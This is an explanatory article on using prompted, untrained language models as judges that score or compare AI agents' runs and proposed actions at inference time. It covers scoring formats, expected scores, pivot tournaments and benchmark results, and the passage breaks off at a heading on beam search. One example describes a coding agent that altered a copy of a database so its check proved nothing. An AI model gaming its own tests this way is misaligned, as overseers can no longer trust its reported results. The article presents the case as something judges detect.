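# Using an untrained language model as the reward model that guides an agent at inference time

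## What does it mean to use an untrained language model as a reward model?

A reward model is a program that scores how good a piece of an AI system's work is. Engineers usually build one by labeling examples of good and bad work and training a neural network to predict the labels. They can then use the scores to train another model through reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of several attempts by a model that has already been trained.

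The second use does not change the model being helped. For example, an AI agent that repairs software can make five attempts at a repair, and a scorer can pick the one to keep. A large language model can already read an attempt and comment on it, so one shortcut is to skip the training and ask a language model which attempt is best. "Untrained" here means untrained for scoring. The model has had all the ordinary training of a language model, but nobody has adjusted its weights (the numbers that training sets) to make it a better scorer.

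### An agent's task as a loop

An agent, in this field, is a language model that acts on an environment such as a website, a file system or a game. It takes an action, reads what comes back, and chooses the next action in the light of it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an environment whose tasks are short enough to follow by hand. It is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 shopping requests written by crowdworkers. One request asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. An attempt might go like this:

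| Step | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "waterproof black and blue sneaker" | A page of results |
| 2 | Click on one of the products | The product's page, with price and options |
| 3 | Choose the colour "black and blue" | The same page, with the colour selected |
| 4 | Buy | The task ends and the reward arrives |

The shop gives no reward before the purchase. At that point a program compares the product with the conditions behind the request, which in this case are two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price limit:

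reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The type match lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. An agent that buys a waterproof black-and-blue sneaker for 80 dollars, but with hard soles, meets three of the four conditions and earns 0.75. It could have opened the product description to check the soles, but it received no signal along the way that it should. The agent also never sees the list of attributes, so it has to rely on the text of the product pages.

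*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop in symbols. The starting state s₁ = (u, o₀) consists of the instruction u and the first observation o₀. At step t the agent samples an action aₜ from its policy π(· | sₜ) and the environment returns an observation oₜ. Both are added to the history, so the next state is sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). The loop stops when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The environment gives a reward between 0 and 1, only at the last step. Each state is the whole history so far, so whoever scores a state can see everything the agent has done and read.

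The symbol π stands for the *policy*, the model that chooses the agent's next action. A *run*, which most papers call a "trajectory", is one complete attempt at a task, including all its actions and observations. An *outcome score* rates a finished run, such as the sneaker purchase. A *process score* rates a single step or an unfinished run. For example, it might rate whether clicking on a certain product was a good move given the page of results.

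### What it takes to train a scorer

A *trained reward model* is a model whose weights were fitted to predict how good a run or a step is. The distinction between scoring outcomes and scoring steps comes from work on mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared a model trained on whether the final answer was right with a model trained on labels for each step. The second model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of those probabilities is the solution's score. Step labels are expensive to collect. According to *ScalePRM* (2025), the best-known dataset of this kind took 800,000 labels from human annotators and covered 12,000 problems.

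For agents, it is not even clear what the label should be. A line of algebra is right or wrong by itself, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that step labels in reasoning record whether each step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. Clicking on a shoe is neither correct nor incorrect by itself, but it is a good move if good purchases tend to follow. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the value of such a step therefore has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

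A state's value is usually estimated by the Monte Carlo method, which runs the policy from that state to the end several times and averages the final rewards. If four continuations from one product page earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the page's estimated value is 0.75. Xia and colleagues applied this method to about 12,000 task instructions from three environments (the web shop, a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory). For each instruction, they grew a tree of possible runs over 40 rounds. In each round they picked a promising state, sampled up to five next actions from it, played each new state through to the end, and passed the rewards back up the tree. They discarded states with fewer than three visits and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the values of the remaining states by minimising the squared error.

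All of this requires an environment where the agent can return to an earlier state. Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that many real environments don't allow this: an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't undo it and try something else. They also argue that human labels for long runs cost too much, and that reward models trained for one domain often fail in another. Step-by-step scoring is therefore hardest to build for the agents that need it most.

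*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the human labour by training a reward model on examples that no person labelled. A language-model agent explores an environment, and a language model then describes what each run accomplished. That description becomes the instruction, and the run becomes a correct example of following it. Changing some of the run's actions produces a failed example for the same instruction. The reward model R learns to score the good run h⁺ above the bad run h⁻ for the same instruction x by minimising −log σ(R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method still needs a round of training and an environment that an agent can explore without doing harm.

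### Asking instead of training

The alternative is to use a *judge*, which here means a language model prompted, rather than trained, to score or choose among runs or steps. Suppose the policy makes five runs at the sneaker request and stops each one just before paying. The judge receives the request, the five histories and an instruction to name the run that best satisfies the request. The agent then completes that purchase and drops the others. This process changes neither the policy's weights nor the judge's.

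Such a scorer is *training-free*, meaning that building it doesn't update any weights. Somebody still has to write the prompt, each judgment takes computation, and the histories of long runs make prompts long. Irreversible actions can also still cause problems. Comparing five finished runs requires carrying out all five, which is easy in a simulated shop but awkward in a real one, where finishing a run means paying for a purchase. A judge can avoid this by comparing proposed actions before the agent takes any of them, but it then has less information to use.

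In return, the approach can be applied to many kinds of tasks by changing the prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for avoiding trained reward models, which they describe as limited by their training data and prone to fail outside it. They apply one prompted scoring method to programming, robotics and medical tasks.

### Judging while the agent works, and judging to train it

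A language model's verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is easy to confuse with their use at inference time because both are called reward modelling. In reinforcement learning, the verdicts change the policy's weights, and the judge is no longer needed once training ends. At inference time, the verdicts change only which action or run the agent chooses, and the judge is needed for every task.

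The older result that people tend to cite as evidence that untuned models can judge well is of the first kind. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to solve interactive tasks. The direct way was to let the model act. The indirect way was to show it pairs of observations, ask which showed more progress towards the goal, fit a reward function to the answers, and train a separate agent on that reward. They tested both on web pages, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot control. The indirect way did well in all four. The direct way did about as well only on the web pages, even though it used GPT-4o and the judges were smaller open models. They concluded that language models "excel at reward modeling" without task-specific fine-tuning.

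That result gives some support to using untrained judges at inference time, but less than it seems to, because only the judge in this experiment was untrained. Its answers were used to fit a reward function, which then guided many rounds of reinforcement learning. A function fitted to many comparisons can average out many wrong ones, whereas a judge that picks one run out of five has no averaging to correct its errors. In their 2025 version, Klissarov and colleagues also added the learned reward to the acting language model's prompt as text, and its performance did not change significantly. This is different from choosing among candidates, so it isn't direct evidence against judges, but it suggests that a good reward signal needs some mechanism to turn it into better actions.

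### Is checking easier than doing?

The main reason to expect an untrained judge to work is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples in a 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking a finished sudoku is much faster than solving one. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Chen and colleagues rely on the same premise. An agent looking for a particular canvas sneaker must get a whole sequence of searches and clicks right, but checking the result only requires comparing the final page with the request.

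There is also evidence that good runs are available to select. Kwok and colleagues pooled the runs of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. For 98.9 percent of the tasks, at least one run in the pool had succeeded. An ideal selector, or *oracle*, would thus have solved nearly the whole benchmark without any improvement to the agents.

Chen and colleagues concluded from this premise that a reward model should be easier to *train* than a policy. Users of the premise sometimes need the further claim that no training is needed at all, which the premise doesn't establish and which depends on what the judge has already learned. Suppose the product page describes the sneaker's upper only by a fabric's trade name, and the policy buys the sneaker though it has not learned whether that fabric keeps out water. A judge built on the same language model has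 the same gap, and it will approve the run because the reasoning is familiar. A judge of finished runs does have the benefit of hindsight, since the history shows how the environment responded to each action, which the policy could only guess at when it acted. Hindsight presumably helps more when those responses reveal the mistake, as an error message does, than when the wrong shoe goes through checkout smoothly.

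Checking a result is not always easier than producing it. Wei's own list includes tasks where checking takes about as long as doing, such as following someone else's data-processing code, and tasks where it takes longer, such as fact-checking an essay. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which language models generated better than they verified. Even the shopping example is harder than it looks. Yao and colleagues' expert human shoppers could read every page before buying, but they met all the conditions in only 59.6 percent of tasks, partly because they lacked patience.

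In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how judging depends on knowledge. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions as correct or incorrect. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. The link was strong on problems of medium difficulty and weaker on easy ones, while on hard ones judging improved only past a certain threshold of ability. Judges recognised correct solutions less reliably when the problem was hard, and they missed a larger share of strong models' errors than of weak models' errors. None of these were agent tasks, but if the pattern carries over to them, a judge would be least reliable on the hard tasks and strong policies for which people most want one.

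### From chat answers to agents

Language-model judging began as a way to grade chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a cheap substitute for the people who compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The result made the method respectable, and "LLM-as-a-judge" became its standard name.

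Human preference is the standard for a chat answer, but an agent's run can be factually right or wrong, since the shoes are either waterproof or not. The 2023 results were less encouraging on questions with a correct answer. In a small test on ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. Some of the failures were on problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown had misled it. A judge can therefore fail even when it has the knowledge it needs, and an agent working on a new task has no reference solution, which was the best remedy in that test.

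Chen and colleagues report that by 2024 several groups were prompting language models for rewards inside agents that searched over possible actions. They themselves preferred a small trained model because they considered state-of-the-art judges expensive and hard to scale. Xia and colleagues then asked whether a language model could guide an agent "without reward learning". They tested a prompted judge and two trained reward models on the same nine agent tasks. The prompted judge, which had 8 billion parameters, did not help overall.

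That answer concerned one small model and one prompt, and later work has reopened the question with larger models and different ways of asking. Kwok and colleagues reached 86.5 percent on Terminal-Bench V2 by having a language model select among runs, without training it to score them. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaces the single score with judges that are themselves agents. They run checks on each candidate's work and rank the candidates by how much of the task those checks confirm.

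## How is a language model made to score runs or choose between them?

A judge can help an agent choose among its runs in three ways. It can score each run separately, compare the runs two at a time, or read all of them and name the best. Short prompts for the sneaker request could look like this:

| Format | Short prompt | Calls for N runs | Runs per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one run | "Here are a shopping request and the record of one attempt. Rate from 1 to 5 how well the chosen product meets the request." | N | 1 |
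| Compare two | "Here are a shopping request and the records of attempts A and B. Which product meets the request better? Answer A or B." | N(N − 1)/2 to cover every pair | 2 |
| Pick from a list | "Here are a shopping request and the records of attempts 1 to 5. Give the number of the attempt whose product meets the request best." | 1 | N |

Prompts in real use are longer. The single-score template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, includes a list of qualities to assess and an instruction to reason step by step before giving the number.

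The formats differ mainly in how much the judge has to read. Suppose each run is 20,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). Scoring five runs separately takes five calls and 100,000 tokens. Comparing every pair takes ten calls and 400,000 tokens, because each run appears in four prompts. Listing all five together takes one call and 100,000 tokens, but the runs have to fit into one prompt. With 20 runs, comparing every pair takes 190 calls and 7.6 million tokens, and the list takes a single prompt of 400,000 tokens, which is more than some models accept.

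A list is most practical when the candidates are short. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses a list to choose an agent's next action. At every turn the judge receives the history so far and several proposed actions, reasons about them and returns the number of the best one. The proposals share a history, so the prompt needs to contain it only once.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) tested a format between the pair and the full list. The method shuffles the candidates, splits them into small groups and has the judge score each group's members together. It repeats this with new random groups and averages each candidate's scores. With N candidates, groups of K and M rounds, this takes MN/K calls. For 128 candidates in groups of four, one round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for scoring each candidate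 alone and 8,128 for comparing every pair.

### What a judge gains from seeing the alternatives

One of Buvanesh and colleagues' test problems asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576, but 67 of the 128 attempts gave 576, typically by assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1. When the judge was given one of these wrong attempts alone, it scored the attempt 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 readings. When the same attempt was in random groups of four, the score was 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 readings. In one such reading, the judge started by comparing the final answers, and their disagreement led it to identify the faulty assumption.

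Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that a judge that sees only one solution has no common scale to measure it against, so it tends to overrate wrong solutions that look plausible. The conference version reports that comparing solutions in pairs improved success by up to 10 percent over scoring them one at a time, on tasks that included software and terminal agents.

The benefit of comparisons over single scores varies a lot between tasks. Kwok and colleagues tested both on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software-repair tasks, of which the base model solved 23.5 percent. Selecting by single scores raised this to 29.7 percent, and V1's comparisons raised it to 31.0 percent with three times as many calls, so most of the gain came from using a judge at all. The format mattered more on problems from a mathematics competition, where the base model solved 52.0 percent, single scores raised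 this to 63.5 percent, and comparisons raised it to 73.3 percent.

Whether direct comparison or separate scoring is more accurate also depends on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested several models on pairs of chat answers that people had ranked. GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared the answers directly (90.5 percent) than when it scored them separately (88.0 percent). Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did better with separate scores (79.3 percent against 76.8 percent). Wang and colleagues think a judge needs to be fairly capable to make use of the second answer.

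### Why do single scores tie?

A judge that scores runs with a whole number from 1 to 5 can easily give two different runs the same score, which leaves the choice between them to chance. In an April post, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a typical tie, in which both runs get a 4. They found ties in 27 percent of comparisons between runs on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks.

Judges tend not to use all of a finer scale, so ties can remain common. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score chat answers from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of pairs tied. On a matched set of pairs, asking for a direct comparison instead cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent. When Wang and colleagues extended their scale from 9 levels to 99, ties fell from 35 to 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from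 17 to 20 percent for GPT-4o.

Many of these ties hide a preference. Before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The usual procedure keeps the most probable score and throws away the rest, so, as *TrustJudge* (2025) points out, quite different sets of probabilities can lead to the same number. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale reads two runs at the sneaker request. Run A chose a shoe with a "cushioned" sole, and the product page in run B doesn't mention the sole. The judge's probabilities might be:

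| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 |
| Run B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 4 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6 |

The printed scores tie at 4, but run A has a clearly higher *expected score*, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. Probabilities can also break ties between yes-or-no verdicts, which are common. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) ranks answers by the probability of "yes" instead of by the verdict itself.

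*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) traces the formula to G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text. Wang and colleagues found that the expected score was more accurate than the most probable one in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test. On pairs where the most probable scores tied, the expected scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B were higher for the better answer about 70 percent of the time. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that expected scores are usually more accurate, but they could not recommend a particular scale because the best range of scores changed with the judge and the dataset.

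Asking the judge to reason before it scores makes the expected score less useful, because after writing out an argument the judge usually puts nearly all the probability on one number. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's single scores by more than half, and judges that scored without reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Those tests used chat answers, for which a first impression may be good enough. In the maths test by Zheng and colleagues in the previous section, however, reasoning more than halved the number of wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted. A run with dozens of commands and error messages seems closer to a maths problem than to a chat answer.

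### The score in LLM-as-a-Verifier

The method of Kwok and colleagues, published in July 2026, combines comparison, reasoning and expected scores. The judge reads the task, one criterion and two runs, labelled A and B. It analyses both runs, then scores each for correctness on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters rather than numbers, so each level is a single token whose probability can be read directly.

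The score of a run τ on a task x is

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

Here v_g is one of the G score tokens, φ(v_g) is the number it stands for, and p(v_g | x, c, τ) is the probability the judge gives it under criterion c. The sum over g is the expected score from the example above. The other two sums average it over C criteria and K repetitions. Repeating helps because the judge can reason differently each time and give different probabilities, which may restore some of the spread that reasoning removes.

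The standard setting is G = 20, K = 8 and C = 3, which means 24 readings of every pair. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the run meets all the task's requirements, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs and tool outputs show no signs of failure. Kwok and colleagues wrote these criteria by hand and suggest that a later version could learn them or generate them for each field.

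The formula mentions only one run, but the judge has both in front of it. A run's score can therefore change with its opponent, and the method needs a way to combine the results of many pairings. It first rescales the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1. It then converts each pair of scores into a preference with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for estimating who wins a contest from the strengths of the contestants:

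P(τᵢ beats τⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

On the example's five-point scale, 4.4 becomes 0.85 and 3.6 becomes 0.65. The difference is 0.2, so run A beats run B with probability 0.55.

That number is low for a judge that clearly prefers run A because the formula gives only 0.73 even when a perfect score is compared with the lowest possible one. The "probabilities" are useful for ranking runs, but they are a poor measure of how often the judge is right. The curve is also almost straight over such a narrow range, so averaging the preferences gives nearly the same ranking as averaging the differences in score.

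This matters for a criticism in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, which applied the method to 180 runs and found that 77 percent of the final scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. In 14 of 36 tasks, the top two runs were less than 0.02 apart, so the selection does depend on small differences. But if the final scores are averages of these preferences, as in the original method, some of the clustering comes from the conversion and would occur even if the judge's preferences were strong.

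### Comparing every run with a few leaders

With 24 readings per pair, comparing all 190 pairs of 20 runs would take 4,560 readings for one task. Kwok and colleagues reduce this with a *pivot tournament*:

1. Arrange the N runs in a random circle and compare each run with its neighbours. This takes N comparisons. Every run appears once as A and once as B, so any preference of the judge for one position cancels out on average.
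2. Average each run's preferences and choose the k best runs as *pivots*.
3. Compare every other run with every pivot, which takes k(N − k) comparisons, and the pivots with one another, which takes k(k − 1)/2.
4. Select the run with the highest average preference over all its comparisons. The average is necessary because pivots take part in more comparisons than other runs.

For N = 20 and k = 3, the total is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, or 39 percent of the 190 possible pairs. The actual number is slightly lower because the algorithm skips pairs it already compared in the circle. The algorithm saves few comparisons when the pool is small. For example, three runs arranged in a circle are all neighbours, so the first step already compares every pair.

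Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on Terminal-Bench V2 with 20 runs per task. They compared the tournament with V1's schedule, which first pairs each run with a few others and then repeatedly pairs runs whose current scores are close.

| Selection method | Pairs compared, all tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (average run) | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, medium budget | 4,200 | 65.6% |
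| Pivot tournament, k = 3 | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| V1, largest budget | 9,800 | 65.5% |
| Pivot tournament, k = 9 | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

The first 1,400 comparisons added 12 points, and the next 11,700 added fewer than three. Comparing runs at all matters much more than which schedule is used. At the medium budget, the pivot tournament leads V1 by about half a point, which is less than one task on a benchmark of 89. The reason to use the tournament is that it comes close to the result of comparing every pair with about a third of the compute.

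A knockout tournament takes even less compute, since finding a winner among 20 runs requires only 19 matches. But a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best run. If one run out of 16 is correct, it has to win four matches in a row, and a judge that is right 78 percent of the time would let it through in only 37 percent of cases (0.78⁴), assuming that its errors are independent. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a tournament in which several judges, each looking at a different aspect, vote on every match to make the result more reliable.

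Random groups may give better accuracy for the compute used than any of these schedules, at least outside agent tasks. Buvanesh and colleagues compared random groups of four with the pivot tournament, using a single criterion for both methods and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, as the judge of its own solutions. The groups scored 8 points higher on competition mathematics. On programming problems, they matched the tournament's accuracy with two-thirds of the total compute. However, four long agent runs are harder to put into one prompt than four short solutions.

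### What the extra readings buy

To find out which parts of the method matter, Kwok and colleagues sampled 200 runs from Terminal-Bench and measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful run higher than a failed run at the same task. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

| What they increased | From | To | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score tokens (G) | 1 | 20 | 73.1% → 77.5% |
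| Repetitions (K) | 1 | 16 | 74.7% → 77.4% |
| Criteria (C) | 1 | 3 | 75.2–76.4% → 78.3% |

A scale with only one level would give every run the same score, so G = 1 presumably means that they read only the most probable token. The three gains overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total improvement. The first two rows end at almost the same accuracy, apparently because they end at the same setting. All three gains are modest, and their exact sizes are uncertain because the sample is small.

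Expected scores eliminated ties. The judge that printed its scores tied in 26.7 percent of comparisons after one reading and in 5.5 percent after averaging 16. One reading with expected scores was about as accurate as 16 with printed scores, so anyone who can see the model's probabilities needs far fewer readings.

Removing ties is not the same as removing errors, as one of their examples illustrates. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, it gave up waiting, made a modified copy of the database and used that for the comparison. Kwok and colleagues had the judge assess this pair 100 times:

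| Scoring method | Correct run ahead | Tie | Failed run ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The printed scores never favoured the wrong run, but they mostly tied. If a coin flip had settled the ties, they would have selected the correct run about 56 times, so the real improvement is from 56 to 69 and then to 77. However, the judge now sometimes prefers the wrong run where it used to give a tie. The change is good for an agent that has to submit something, but would be less good for a system that could respond to a tie by asking a person.

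Repetition has a limit that the number of readings can't overcome. Suppose p is the probability that the judge ranks a certain wrong candidate above a certain right one. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part, the squared bias, disappears only when the judge is always right. The second part, the variance, is largest when the judge is equally likely to prefer either candidate and disappears when it always ranks the pair the same way. Averaging many readings makes the judge more consistent, which helps if it leans towards the right candidate and does harm if it leans towards the wrong one. In their tests on mathematics, programming and puzzles, the squared bias made up 66 to 87 percent of the remaining error after 20 rounds. They found the same pattern on agent tasks with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which levelled off about 9 points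 below the oracle when choosing among eight of its own runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Results on four benchmarks

Kwok and colleagues applied the full method to command-line work, software repair, robotics and medical records. They report agents' success rates for all of these except robotics, where they report the share of video pairs in which the judge correctly identified the robot that had made more progress.

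| Benchmark | Candidates | Baseline | LLM-as-a-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five runs of GPT-5.5 | 83.1% (average run) | 86.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One run each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% (average run); 76.8% (Opus alone) | 78.2% |
| RoboRewardBench | 500 pairs of robot videos | 70.8% (same judge, printed scores); 81.4% (best trained reward model) | 87.4% |
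| MedAgentBench | Five runs of Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% (average run) | 73.3% |

The gains for agents are real but small. An oracle would have reached 92.1 percent on Terminal-Bench, where the judge gained 3.4 of the 9 available points. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained 2.1 of 8.3. Even that overstates the judge's benefit, because the pool mixed runs from different models, and always submitting the run from Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored 76.8 percent without a judge. The judge beat that simple rule by 1.4 points, or seven of the benchmark's 500 software issues.

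The coding results are interesting because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is older and weaker than the agents it ranked and could not have solved many of these tasks itself. The database example suggests how it could still judge their work. It read in the log that the agent had abandoned the original query and changed the database before testing, and it concluded that the test proved nothing. It did not have to write a better query to see this.

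The improvement holds across agents. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a different scaffold (the software that connects a model to its environment), success on Terminal-Bench V2 rose from 74.7 to 79.4 percent. In their April post, Kwok and colleagues report a rise from 81.8 to 86.4 percent with the same model and yet another scaffold. The much larger gain in the tournament test, from 52.6 to about 67 percent, came from a pool with more runs and a much lower average, which gave the selector more room to improve the result. Newer agents also leave room for selection. On Terminal-Bench 4, an oracle choosing among five runs would add 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Buvanesh and colleagues.

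Qwen 3.6 35B, an open model that can process images, judged the robot videos. With a single reading, it was right in 81.5 percent of pairs, matching the best trained reward model in the comparison. Repeating the reading eight times produced the six-point lead. Repetition helped more here than on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because a model's judgments of a video vary more from one reading to the next.

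### When the judge's probabilities are hidden

The method needs token probabilities, which the companies behind some of the strongest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, don't provide. Kwok and colleagues therefore use two models. GPT-5.5 reads both runs and writes an analysis. Gemini 2.5 Flash then receives the task, the runs and that analysis, and the researchers compute the expected scores from Gemini's token probabilities.

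| Readings averaged | GPT-5.5's printed scores | GPT-5.5's analysis, Gemini's expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% correct, 10.9% ties | 80.1% correct, no ties |
| 16 | 79.1% correct, 5.0% ties | 81.2% correct, no ties |

The combination was better at every budget, and one reading of it beat 16 printed scores. However, it both replaces printed scores with expected ones and adds a second model that also reads the runs, so some of the improvement could come from the second opinion. Averaging GPT-5.5's printed scores over 16 readings is simpler, and the table shows that it was more accurate than Gemini alone, which reached 77.5 percent with expected scores and the same number of readings. Someone who has to choose between a stronger judge and access to probabilities may therefore do better with the stronger judge.

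Printed scores did less well in a test from November 2026. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* took five runs of each of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks from the data that Kwok and colleagues had released. All five runs had passed in 50 of the tasks and none had in three, so the selection mattered in only 36. With GPT-5.6 Luna printing its scores, LLM-as-a-Verifier selected a passing run in 24 of the 36. The released results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which judged its own runs using token probabilities, correspond to about 28. The judges were different models, so the use of probabilities may not explain the whole gap.

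The checking agents of *Agent-as-a-Verifier* reached 30 of 36 with the same GPT-5.6 Luna. This figure counts a task as solved if any of the runs tied for first place had passed. An agent that can submit only one of the tied runs would sometimes submit a failed one.

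## How do the scores steer an agent?

A score changes what an agent does only if some procedure uses it. The simplest procedure is to finish several runs and keep the one with the highest score. Other procedures use scores during a run to choose the next action, or to decide which unfinished run to continue. The reward model then has to score work before its outcome is known. The agent may also need to return to an earlier point in the task, which is easy in a simulator but sometimes impossible outside one.

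### Choosing among finished runs

In *best-of-N*, the policy makes N complete runs and the agent keeps the one the judge rates best. The judge receives every action and every response from the environment. If the judge picks from a list, it needs only one call at the end, while the other formats need more calls. The agent never returns to an earlier state, but each run needs a fresh copy of the environment so that it doesn't start with files changed by a previous run.

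In *ReasoningBank* (2025), the model that drives the agent also reads all N runs at once and picks the best, with instructions to consider progress, efficiency, loops and the severity of errors. Runs made up of screenshots are harder to read side by side. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) uses a model to condense each run into a short narrative, then a judge to compare the narratives.

Cursor, a commercial code editor with built-in AI agents, added this way of choosing in version 2.2 in December 2025. A user can set several agents to work on the same request, and once all of them have finished, a judge recommends one solution and explains its choice in a comment. The method suits programming because each agent can edit its own copy of the code, and throwing away a copy does no harm. A month after the release, a user reported in the forum thread *How to access multi-agent judging?*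 that no recommendation had ever appeared, and the reply mentioned a known display bug.

Some reported gains from parallel runs are closer to an upper bound than to what an agent would gain in use. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that web agents gained more than 20 points from having four runs instead of one. The same language-model judge apparently selected and graded the runs, so its mistakes in selection would not have lowered the reported score.

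Best-of-N also doesn't change the runs. If all five runs at the sneaker request go wrong at the search page, the judge can only choose among runs that end with the wrong shoes.

### Choosing an action before the agent takes it

An agent can use the judge earlier, to compare proposed actions before carrying one out. For example, on the page of a blue-and-black sneaker, the policy might propose buying the shoe, opening its description, or going back to the results. The agent carries out only the action the judge picks, and the process repeats at the next step. This method works with just one copy of the environment and without having to undo actions, but the judge's choice is based only on the history, not on the result of any proposal.

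*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* states how good the judge's choices have to be. Let V(s) be the policy's expected reward from state s, and Q(s, a) its expected reward if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The *advantage* of the action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The guided agent does at least as well as the unguided one if the chosen actions have an average advantage of zero or more in the states that the guided agent reaches, so the judge can make some mistakes. Suppose the policy is equally likely to buy the shoe, which leads to success half the time, or to open the description, which leads to success 70 percent of the time. The state's value is then 0.6, so the two actions have advantages of −0.1 and +0.1. A judge that picks the better action in 60 percent of such cases gains 0.02 per choice on average, but one that is right less than half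 the time makes the agent worse.

The same study tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two policies and two stronger models as judges. The success rate rose by 3 to 8 points, and the runs used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens. The increase would have been larger if the runs had not become 40 to 50 percent shorter. With four proposals per turn, for example, the policy K2-Horizon generated only 2.7 times as many tokens as before, because it finished in about 41 turns instead of 70. The judges tended to pick actions that edited or tested something over actions that only read files, and they also tended to pick proposals that chained several commands together.

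*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma et al., 2026) found that the judge's ability matters more than the number of proposals. With eight proposals per step, a 9-billion-parameter policy went from 50.0 to 68.0 percent on a lighter version of Terminal-Bench when GPT-5.6 Sol chose from a list, but only to 51.0 percent when the policy itself chose from the same kind of list. Comparing the proposals in pairs raised this to 54.8 percent, but eight proposals make 28 pairs at every step. Over a run, the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens when comparing pairs, compared with 7,000 when scoring each proposal separately and 600 when choosing from a list.

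An agent can save tokens by comparing proposals only when needed. The system in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) scores the policy's first proposal and uses the score to decide whether to ask for alternatives. Its scorer is a trained model, but a prompted judge could apply the same rule.

### Beam search

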